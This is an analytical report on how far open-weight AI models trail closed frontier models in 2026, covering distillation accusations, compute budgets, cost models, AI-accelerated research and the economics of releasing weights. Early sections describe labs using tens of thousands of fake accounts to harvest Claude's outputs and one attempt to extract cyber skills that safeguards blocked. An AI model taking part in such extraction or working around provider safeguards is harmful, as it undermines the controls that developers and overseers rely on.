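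In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic said that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

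Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

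The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company relied on Claude most. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. The totals also combine different uses. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, while Moonshot, according to Anthropic, passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least part of the answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and to do research on model design, which would save its researchers time even if Alibaba never trained a model on the answers.

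At about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough figure that Epoch takes from Lambert, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would contain about 230 billion tokens, more than 50 times the amount in DeepSeek's Qwen experiment. Anthropic also says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected were enough to improve a student model significantly. It didn't publish the size of that improvement or how much any Chinese model gained.

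The US government went further than Anthropic. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy.

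China's commerce ministry replied the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice, and pointed out that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The spokesperson defended distillation in general but did not rebut Anthropic's specific counts.

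Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours export controls against them, so it has an interest in making distillation look important. Outsiders also can't check its attribution, which rests on private account data. There is a little independent evidence. Researchers who compare the words and phrases that models overuse have found signs that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, though Epoch is unsure how much weight this deserves. Large-scale distillation probably happened, but that doesn't establish how much it helped.

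### How much Kimi K3 owes to distillation

In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public only 15 days before K3 and joked that training a frontier model so quickly must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Outside experts complained that the government had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026).

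scaling01 counts 37 days between the two launches instead of 15. Either interval is far too short for pretraining a model of that size, but 37 days might be long enough to add some of Fable's answers in post-training. Xian's reply also leaves open whether Moonshot learned from older Claude models. Anthropic's September report points in that direction. It describes campaigns aimed at Opus models, and its only account of an attempt on Fable concerns Zhipu, which gave up on extracting Fable's cyber skills because of the safeguards.

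Soon after K3's launch, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that distillation from closed American models had contributed to it "to a relatively small degree" at most. He thought K3 was good because Moonshot had improved its data, architecture, tools and training environments together, as a leading American laboratory would. Lambert knows the field well and had met members of the team, but he wrote two months before Anthropic's September report. The 23 million exchanges in that report don't show how much distillation contributed to K3, because they run from May to July and an unknown share came too late for a model announced on 16 July. The exchanges could have contributed more to K3.1 Pro, which got its extra post-training afterwards.

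One test for distillation is to look at abilities that closed models refuse to demonstrate. If an open-weight developer learned mainly from Claude's answers, its models should be weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming, because Claude's safeguards block many hacking requests. scaling01 sees this pattern in GLM-5.2, which did worse on AISI's simulated network attacks than expected from its coding scores. Kimi K3's failure on the Chrome flaws also fits the pattern.

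The pattern has other possible causes. Zhipu and Moonshot may have put less work into hacking, or more into the kinds of coding test whose results they planned to publish. Anthropic says that Zhipu, before releasing its next model, GLM-5.3, collected hacking solutions from another American laboratory's best model and used Claude to grade them. By October, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index. This is consistent with distillation having worked, but Zhipu could also have improved the model through its own training.

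Lambert and the American agencies probably disagree more about how much distillation helped than about what happened. A company can collect an enormous number of Claude's answers and still owe most of its progress to its own pretraining and reinforcement learning. The available evidence better supports calling distillation a substantial aid to post-training than calling it the "critical core", as the agencies do. Settling how much K3 gained would require training it with and without Claude's answers, which only Moonshot could do.

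### Adding up the explanations

With a tenfold shortfall, a six-month lag and compute that doubles every year, open-weight developers need roughly a 4.1-fold advantage. Several modest advantages multiplied together could produce it.

Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they could put a larger share of their chips into development. Lambert gives this as one reason for Moonshot's success. But even a follower with no customers would gain less than a factor of two over Anthropic this way, because Anthropic spent more than half its compute bill in the first half of 2026 on research and development. Moonshot also no longer has so few customers, since demand for K3 was so high that it had to stop taking new subscribers for a time.

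Reuse of published work and the lower cost of catching up should count as a single advantage, because both save money by letting a developer skip experiments. If exploration takes 80% of development compute, a follower that skips half the experiments reduces its compute by a factor of 1.7, and one that skips them all reduces it by a factor of five. Zhipu and MiniMax are probably nearer the lower figure, given how much they spend on experiments. Lambert argues that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next paradigm, and that a laboratory focused on catching up could even end up with the stronger model. R1 gives some support to the first claim, since OpenAI had already shown that a reasoning model was worth building.

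Distillation could add a factor of two or more if Epoch's guess of several-fold savings is right. Suppose the follower gains a factor of 1.5 from serving fewer customers, 1.7 from skipping experiments and 2 from distillation. Multiplied, these give 5.1, which is more than enough. For a twentyfold shortfall, the follower would need a combined advantage of 8.2, so distillation would have to supply a factor of 3.2. These inputs are guesses, and the advantages may overlap, because a developer that distils a strong model can also skip some experiments on post-training data.

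Benchmark tuning makes the lag look shorter without making the model better. In July, scaling01 estimated that K3 was 1.5 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, and a developer can train for both with reinforcement learning. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. To offset their smaller compute, open-weight developers would need an eightfold advantage if the lag were 1.5 months and a 4.6-fold advantage if it were 5.3 months. Much of the apparent advantage may therefore come from the choice of test. Assuming a lag of about six months already allows for most of this effect and still leaves a sizeable advantage to explain.

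Reuse alone is very unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortfall in compute. Combined with distillation and having fewer customers to serve, it can plausibly reduce that shortfall to the equivalent of two- or threefold, which is about what a six-month lag implies. This agrees with Epoch's conclusion in April that poorer laboratories can narrow the gap severalfold but probably can't close it. The estimate assumes the shortfall stays near tenfold. If closed laboratories' budgets grow faster than those of their open competitors, the open laboratories will fall further behind even with the same advantages.

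## Does the cost advantage last as frontier training gets more expensive?

The compute in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025. A dollar spent on chips buys about 30% more compute each year, so the cost of the largest run has risen roughly three- to fourfold a year.

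Total compute budgets have grown about as fast. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in those two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

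| Developer | Period | Spending on compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $16 billion | Development and serving users |
| OpenAI | 2026, planned | $50 billion | Development and serving users |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Development and serving users |
| Zhipu | Year to June 2025 | $216 million | Development only |
| MiniMax | Year to September 2025 | $141 million | Development only |

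Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. If it stayed at that level for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be about $21 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent data centres. That is about 42 times what Zhipu and MiniMax together spent on development compute in the periods above.

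A follower doesn't need to match these budgets in full, because much of the money goes to serving users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between development and serving users in 2025. If it kept the same split in 2026, it would spend about $25 billion on development, still more than 100 times Zhipu's figure from 18 months earlier.

Lambert wrote on Interconnects in July that the Chinese labs had raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American competitors. Their spending can grow quickly from a small base, as Zhipu's did when its development compute bill rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. But that growth gets harder to sustain as the amounts get larger. If Zhipu's spending tripled every year, it would reach $1.9 billion in the year to June 2027 and $5.8 billion a year later.

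### A constant saving on a growing bill

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion to develop a model, and the cost of a frontier model triples every year. A follower saves 80% by skipping every experiment the leader ran, which is more than any real developer is likely to manage. The follower's budget starts at the $200 million it needs and doubles every year.

| Year | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Follower's budget | Share of its cost the follower can pay |
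|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million | 100% |
| 1 | $3 billion | $600 million | $400 million | 67% |
| 2 | $9 billion | $1.8 billion | $800 million | 44% |
| 3 | $27 billion | $5.4 billion | $1.6 billion | 30% |

In year three, the follower still saves 80%, but it needs 27 times as much money as at the start and has only eight times as much. At this rate of cost growth, an 80% saving means the follower's costs reach any given level about 18 months after the leader's. A more realistic saving of 40%, from skipping half the experiments, shortens that lag to less than six months.

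The lag in capability would grow more slowly than these bills suggest. Better methods account for part of the leader's progress, and the follower gets better methods too. Let a be the factor by which methods improve each year, and g_L and g_F the factors by which the leader's and the follower's compute grow. The lag then increases each year by

ln(g_L / g_F) / ln(a × g_L)

With methods that improve threefold a year, as assumed earlier for the expected lag, the formula gives these results:

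| Leader's compute each year | Follower's compute each year | Yearly increase in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | Triples | None |
| Triples | Doubles | 2.2 months |
| Quadruples | Doubles | 3.3 months |
| Quadruples | Stays the same | 6.7 months |

Even in the third case, a six-month lag would take almost two years to double. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, offers a similar explanation for why American laboratories have only a small lead despite much larger budgets. Scores may rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. A follower that always had a tenth of the leader's compute would then stay the same number of points behind, even as the gap in spending grew much larger. An open-weight developer could therefore run out of money long before its models looked much worse than the leader's.

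### Costs that sharing does not reduce

Some ideas need a test that is large compared with the final run. If a convincing test costs a tenth as much as the final run, testing an idea for a $100 million run costs $10 million, and MiniMax could have paid for several such tests a year. For a $1 billion run, the test costs $100 million, or about 70% of MiniMax's spending on development compute for a year.

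As large-scale tests get more expensive, a published result would save other open developers more than it does today. But fewer of them could afford to run such tests, and if only closed laboratories can, the results will probably stay private. How much this matters depends on how many useful ideas look unpromising in small tests. Small proxy runs already work well for choosing data and settings, so the problem is most serious for reinforcement learning, agents and the stability of very large runs.

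Reinforcement learning also needs practice environments, which developers rarely share. Lambert refers to Anthropic's "billion dollar budgets" for data and says that an industry selling data to Chinese laboratories is only now emerging. A follower's percentage saving shrinks if it must pay for these environments itself. For example, a follower that skips half the experiments pays $60 million for a model that cost its original developer $100 million. If each must also spend $50 million on its own environments, the follower pays $110 million and the original developer pays $150 million, so the saving falls from 40% to 27%.

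About three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, whose gains came from more reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a developer with limited compute can still produce enough training environments to make a large improvement, although nobody outside Moonshot knows what those environments cost.

Closed laboratories may get a longer-lasting advantage from their own users. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which they could dominate. People use Claude Code and Codex to do their jobs, and developers can learn where the models fail from users' corrections and abandoned sessions. Lambert says closed laboratories could "potentially" train on this feedback directly, but the size of the benefit is unknown. Moonshot collects feedback through its own service but cannot see how people use weights they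 have downloaded, so it learns less when more of its users run the model themselves.

Closed laboratories can also withhold their best models, which makes distillation harder. In the earlier example, distillation, skipped experiments and fewer customers together gave the follower a 5.1-fold advantage. If the follower faces a tenfold shortfall and compute doubles each year, that advantage implies a lag of about 4.5 months. Without distillation, the lag would be about nine months.

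The real effect would probably be smaller, because followers could still learn from older models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 but released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, in June, so the restriction delayed imitators by about two months. In February, Lambert thought distillation probably explained a large part of how open-weight models kept up, though he expected reinforcement learning to make it less important. By May he was arguing that new limits on distillation would not determine the balance between open and closed models.

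### AI that speeds up its owner's research

AI that does research may be the largest threat to the saving. If a laboratory's best models help it build the next ones, it could pull ahead faster than developers who rely on published papers can follow.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

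The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but is very unsure.

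Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of that evidence concerned possible bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but readers can't check the analysis. The redactions are also indirect evidence about spillovers, since Anthropic evidently believes that competitors could use what METR saw.

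Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. According to Decrypt's account of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company found that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's unusually good score to more compute and organizational investment.

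In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true, because AI can save engineers a lot of time before a capability index starts to rise faster. But the October statement is better evidence because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's was a remark in an interview.

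AI agents still seem to be much better at engineering than at inventing methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Faster engineering makes a laboratory's own experiments cheaper, which reduces the value of borrowing others' results. This also applies to followers if they have similar tools.

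If the leader doubles its rate of progress and a follower six months behind continues at the old rate, the lag should stay at six months for half a year, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. After that, the lag should grow by six months a year.

METR compares progress before and after October 2025. If open-weight developers had been six months behind then and had not sped up, their lag would have reached about ten months by December 2026. With the 1.4-fold figure for all developers, the lag would have reached about eight months. Raschka measured a lag of three months on a broad index in December, and Epoch's cyber index showed six to seven months in October.

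So either open-weight developers have sped up too, or many of the closed laboratories' gains are in models that the public can't use. Some evidence supports each explanation. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude for research on model design, so the tools have already reached at least one competitor. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's progress shows a steady acceleration only when the data include its internal models. The public models alone could instead show a single jump at Mythos Preview.

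Followers could lose the benefit of AI research agents in two ways. Closed laboratories might keep their best agents to themselves for longer, or the benefit might come to depend on running very many agents at once. A laboratory with ten times the compute can run ten times as many agents of the same kind, and followers can't make up that difference by reading technical reports.

### What could preserve the saving

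The percentage a follower saves depends on what share of the leader's spending goes to experiments. Suppose a leader spends $80 million on experiments and $20 million on final runs, and a follower skips half the experiments. If experiments then double in cost every year while final runs triple, the experiments' share of the total falls from 80% to 64% in two years, and the follower's saving falls from 40% to 32%.

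Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI spent more on development compute but used less of it for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Experiments can use a lot of new hardware. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of GPT-4-scale models at the same time. As experiments take up a larger share of compute, a follower could save more, but only if the results are published or become known some other way.

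More developers could share the cost of the open experiments. If one company runs a $10 million test and each of the others spends $1 million to check the result, the average cost per company is $5.5 million with two companies, $2.8 million with five and $1.9 million with ten. Each added company lowers the average by less, because every company that adopts the result still has to pay for its own check. If all these costs tripled in a year, ten companies would pay an average of $5.7 million each, slightly more than two had paid the year before.

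The group grew in 2026. In July, soon after Kimi K3 appeared, Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. It had previously offered its largest models only through its own cloud service. Amazon joined in December with Ergo. Lambert argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that sharing among Chinese laboratories lets new standards converge much faster, while American researchers mostly pass on technical secrets by chatting with friends. But gaining a few members a year isn't enough to offset a tripling of costs.

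Cheaper chips and better methods are more dependable sources of savings. If methods become three times as efficient each year and chips become 30% more cost-effective, the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. A model that costs $100 million to develop today would cost about $26 million in a year and under $7 million in two. Waiting six months would cut the cost in half.

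This makes it very likely that someone will be able to afford an open-weight model at today's frontier within a year or two, even if the current developers run short of money. It doesn't help open-weight developers get closer to the frontier, because the leaders buy the same chips and use at least as many of the new methods. By May 2026, the rental price of a chip-hour had also risen about 30% for the year, which raises costs for open-weight developers that rent their chips. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from their competitors OpenAI and Anthropic.

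That growth can't continue at its present rate for many years. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch calculates that this spending would have to more than double every year to keep the leaders' compute growing fourfold.

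A slower frontier would help open-weight developers, but they would have trouble keeping up in the years before the slowdown. In Epoch's example, the compute left for everyone else still grows nearly 50-fold over the five years, or slightly more than doubles each year. That is close to the third case in the table of lags, so the lag would grow by about three months a year. The example is only illustrative, and open-weight developers could get a larger or smaller share of the remaining compute.

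Open-weight models may also slow progress at the frontier. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist", and Lambert agrees for economic reasons. Customers who can get a nearly equivalent model at a low price will pay less for a closed one, so closed labs have less profit to reinvest and lower valuations. Lambert still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to become two of the most valuable companies in the world, and their 2026 budgets show little sign of this effect so far.

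### How the forecasts have done

A trend line drawn in June predicted that open-weight models' lag behind closed models would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, but he used a different index, so we can't use his figure to judge how wrong the forecast was. On the Intelligence Index, which the forecast used, the forecast was nearly right in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, then about a month old. By early December, the best closed models were well ahead again.

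The forecast's main weakness was visible from the start. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) found that much of the apparent catching up came from programming, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. Once open-weight models caught up in programming, it could no longer shorten the average lag, so there was little reason to expect the average to keep falling to zero. A forecast based instead on the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* would have predicted a growing lag.

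A forecast for a single day also depends heavily on release schedules. A prediction of the average over several months would be much easier to judge, and Epoch's averages of 3.5 and four months have been far steadier than any trend line.

Lambert gave reasons for his forecasts but still got the direction of the next change wrong. In February he thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely. In May he expected American closed laboratories to clearly draw ahead, partly because of user feedback and partly because he thought Chinese developers would have trouble raising money. About two months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Lambert lowered his estimate of the lag to three to five months.

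He acknowledged the weak point in his argument in both February and May, when he wrote that it was surprising that closed laboratories' much larger budgets had not already produced a growing lead. Forecasts based mainly on compute had been too pessimistic about open-weight models for at least a year, and so was the May forecast. Comparing budgets leaves out efficiency gains such as Kimi K3's 2.5-fold improvement over K2.

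People also underestimated the closed laboratories. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. A forecaster who was right about only the open developers or only the closed ones would have badly misjudged the lag between them.

The financial part of Lambert's May forecast can't be properly tested until the 2027 models are released, because he expected funding difficulties to begin in late 2026 at the earliest and to affect models three to nine months later. K3 and K3.1 Pro came too early to count against the forecast, but they show that Moonshot could still afford to stay close to the frontier in a year when OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute.

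## Who pays for open-weight models, and will developers keep releasing them?

Moonshot pays nearly the whole cost of developing a Kimi model. Once it publishes the weights, hosting companies can sell access to the model, customers can run it themselves, and other laboratories can build on it. Most of them pay nothing toward the next model. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and it gets worse as the leading developers' budgets rise.

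A developer can still earn money from a model it has given away. Suppose customers would spend R_c on the model if it were closed, and R_o if it were open and many companies hosted it. If the developer makes a share s of the open sales through its own service, and collects a fraction r of what other hosts earn, its income is

R_o × (s + r(1 − s))

Releasing the weights raises the developer's income only if this is more than R_c. A developer that keeps half the sales and collects nothing from other hosts needs total sales to double to break even. If the other hosts pay it 30% of their sales, total sales need to rise by only 54%. The formula understates the value of royalties because it leaves out the cost of serving users, and other hosts pay for the chips they use.

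### Why volunteers can't fill the gap

Open-source software has a free-rider problem too, but volunteers do much of the work. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that skilled engineers' time is expensive, but they can donate it. Training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and electricity, which somebody has to buy. Olmo 3 needed about $17 million of chip time. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, adds that if the distillation accusations are true, closed laboratories are paying part of the cost of open models.

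Some companies give software away to protect a more profitable business. In *What comes next with open models* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert recalls the investor Bill Gurley's explanation that Google gave away Android so that nothing would stand between users and its search engine. Google could afford this because software has no variable costs. Weights are also cheap to copy, but models soon become outdated, and Lambert estimates that competing well costs billions. He concludes that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models.

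### Reasons companies have had for releasing weights

Developers most often release open-weight models to get attention. Lambert notes that one good release can win a company many users without a marketing campaign or contracts with large customers. Releases also draw investors' attention. According to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a report on Moonshot's plan to list its shares in Hong Kong, the company's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion after Kimi K3. Developers also get feedback from outside users.

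Moonshot also had too few chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it announced K3. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that releasing the weights lets a company use all the computing capacity that others have built. A chip shortage reduces the business a company loses by releasing its weights, because other hosts can serve customers it would have turned away anyway.

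Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models. If a few giant customers did all of this work, they could design their own chips and pay Nvidia less. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, and Artzi both give this as Nvidia's motive for supporting open models. Nvidia has to do so without offending the closed laboratories that buy its chips, and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, avoided choosing between open and closed models. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing," he told an audience in March, according to NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*.

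Alibaba and Amazon sell cloud computing, so a popular open model can bring them customers even if they charge nothing for the weights. Amazon says customers asked for a model they could run on their own hardware or adapt with their own data. But the fastest version of Ergo, Amazon's open model, is on Amazon's own cloud. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a preview on Amazon's Trainium chips generates 2,200 tokens a second, against just over 400 for the standard service. Ergo's design also favours Amazon's chips, and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) said it was unclear how easily other companies could run it at first.

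Meituan, which delivers food, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, train models for a different reason. They want control of a technology their products will depend on, since an outside supplier could raise its prices or start competing with them. They lose little revenue by publishing the weights because neither company depends on selling access to models. Meituan has also hedged by investing in Moonshot. It was among the investors who put more than $2 billion into the company in May, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

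### Charging the hosts

Moonshot AI is trying to collect royalties on Kimi K3 through its licence without closing the model. Companies that host K3 must make a deal with Moonshot if their total yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million, even if almost none of it comes from K3. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt. According to Interconnected, a technology blog, the requirement to make a deal is new, and Moonshot previously required large users of Kimi models only to display the model's name.

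Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3 on their clouds. Its talks with them were at an early stage in late August, according to a Reuters report summarized in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT reports that two smaller companies, Chinasoft International and DigitalOcean, have confirmed agreements with Moonshot but have not disclosed the terms.

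A licence like this is easier to enforce for a very large model. Outlook Business cites analysts who expect few users to run K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on their own machines, so most customers have to use a host that Moonshot can identify. Anyone can run a small model on a laptop, and collecting royalties from all those users would be impractical. Revenue sharing therefore gives companies a new reason to release their largest models, which are the most expensive to make.

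Royalties may also keep prices up. When the K3 weights came out, seven companies were already offering the model on OpenRouter, and Willison (2026) noticed that most of them charged the same price. Lambert has another explanation for weak price competition among hosts: OpenAI and Anthropic have bought so much computing capacity that hosts can't get enough chips. Either way, customers benefit less from openness than they would if there were plenty of hosts and spare chips.

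Amazon released Ergo under a revenue-sharing licence too. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Brand said such licences were becoming more common, and Lambert replied that nobody outside the companies knows whether the licences bring in enough money to last.

### Revenue and investors

Chinese developers' revenue rose very quickly in 2026, though from a low level. LatePost gives these figures, with yuan amounts converted here at about 6.7 to the dollar.

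| Developer | Revenue in 2026 | Latest annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion, August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | Over $800 million, August |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January to July | None published |
| Moonshot | None published | Over $300 million, mid-June |

Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2026 was less than the $183 million it had spent on development compute alone in the first half of 2025. The August figure of $1.6 billion a year is far more encouraging. At that rate, Zhipu would earn $133 million a month, nearly as much as in the previous six months together. But LatePost warns that Zhipu and MiniMax have not made clear which revenue they are annualizing. They may be including only subscriptions and other regular income, or all recent revenue, including one-off projects.

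A model company's costs rise with its revenue because it needs more chips to serve more requests, whereas a software company can add a customer almost for free. In July, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) described open-weight AI as a money-losing business.

Investors are covering the difference. In September, Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of about $50 billion and hoped to raise another $3 billion by listing its shares. DeepSeek was worth around $74 billion and Zhipu $66 billion, according to China Money Network. With the $2 billion from May, a successful listing would give Moonshot $5 billion, enough to have paid Anthropic's compute bill for about three and a half months in the first half of 2026. That is a lot for a company that has stayed close to the frontier on much less, but investors expect a return, and public shareholders may ask why Moonshot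 gives away its best product.

### Companies that changed their minds

Meta shows how quickly a company's support for open models can disappear. Its last Llama generation came out in April 2025. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. By April 2026, Lambert listed a new open-weight model from Meta as only a "maybe" for the year. Meta then changed course again, signing an open letter in favour of open models that July, and by December Amazon was comparing Ergo with Meta's Muse Spark Open. But Meta is still not near the front. On AutomationBench-AA, a public test that Amazon did not run itself, Muse Spark Open scored 49.7, compared with 73.3 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

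Alibaba has moved both toward and away from open releases within months. In March 2026, Lambert wrote that departures of key staff had left Qwen's future uncertain. But in July Alibaba promised to release the weights of one of its largest models, Qwen 3.8, and the Chinese press reported the release on 13 August. Exploring ChatGPT reports that Alibaba was preparing a licence under which large commercial users of Qwen 3.8 Max would pay it part of their revenue.

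Amazon's change was even more abrupt. In July it shut its AGI laboratory and laid off staff. Outsiders assumed that its own model programme had ended, but Ergo came out just over four months later.

In April 2026, Lambert predicted that more companies would release small models and fewer would release fully open models near the frontier. He was right about the frontier, as none of the strongest releases since then has been fully open. But the supply of large open-weight models grew in the second half of the year, when Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon released new ones. Licences became stricter over the same period, so companies seem to be looking for a position between fully open and closed.

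### Lambert's case for a consortium

Lambert made that prediction in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, where he argues that a group of companies will eventually have to fund open models together. As models improve, a company can earn more by selling the best ones, so it is more tempted to keep them closed. Training costs also rise from millions of dollars to billions, which few companies can afford alone. Meanwhile, more businesses build on open-weight models and need to know that somebody will make the next one. Lambert expects many of them to each pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough companies join.

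A $1 billion model would cost ten members $100 million each, or fifty members $20 million each. Members could influence decisions such as the model's size, and could get the model early so they can prepare their own tools.

A consortium doesn't remove the free-rider problem, though. A company that stays out pays nothing and gets the same weights on release day, so membership has to offer something more. Members could influence the model, but each would have little say in a group of fifty. Delaying the public release would make members' early access more valuable, but a delay of several months would put the consortium's open model that much further behind the frontier.

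Lambert admits his instinct is that such a project will fail. A consortium has to please many members, while a good model needs a team with one clear goal. Chinese developers have avoided a shared base model for much the same reason. One reader replied that earlier consortia had failed over governance and pooling intellectual property. Another expected every member to privately improve the shared model, which would leave the public version as a minimum starting point.

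Talent may be harder to secure than money. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said on a podcast in November that talent was the real obstacle to an American rival to Kimi or DeepSeek. He thinks most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are spread over a hundred startups. Some companies have spent more than the best Chinese laboratories and still trail them. Lambert agrees with Patel, and recruiting is a serious difficulty for his own proposal, because fifty companies can pool their money much more easily than they can persuade top researchers to work for a consortium.

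Lambert also has a stake in the outcome. He is the executive director of Trillium Labs, a nonprofit that promotes open research on frontier AI, as Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience* discloses.

### Nvidia's coalition and public funding

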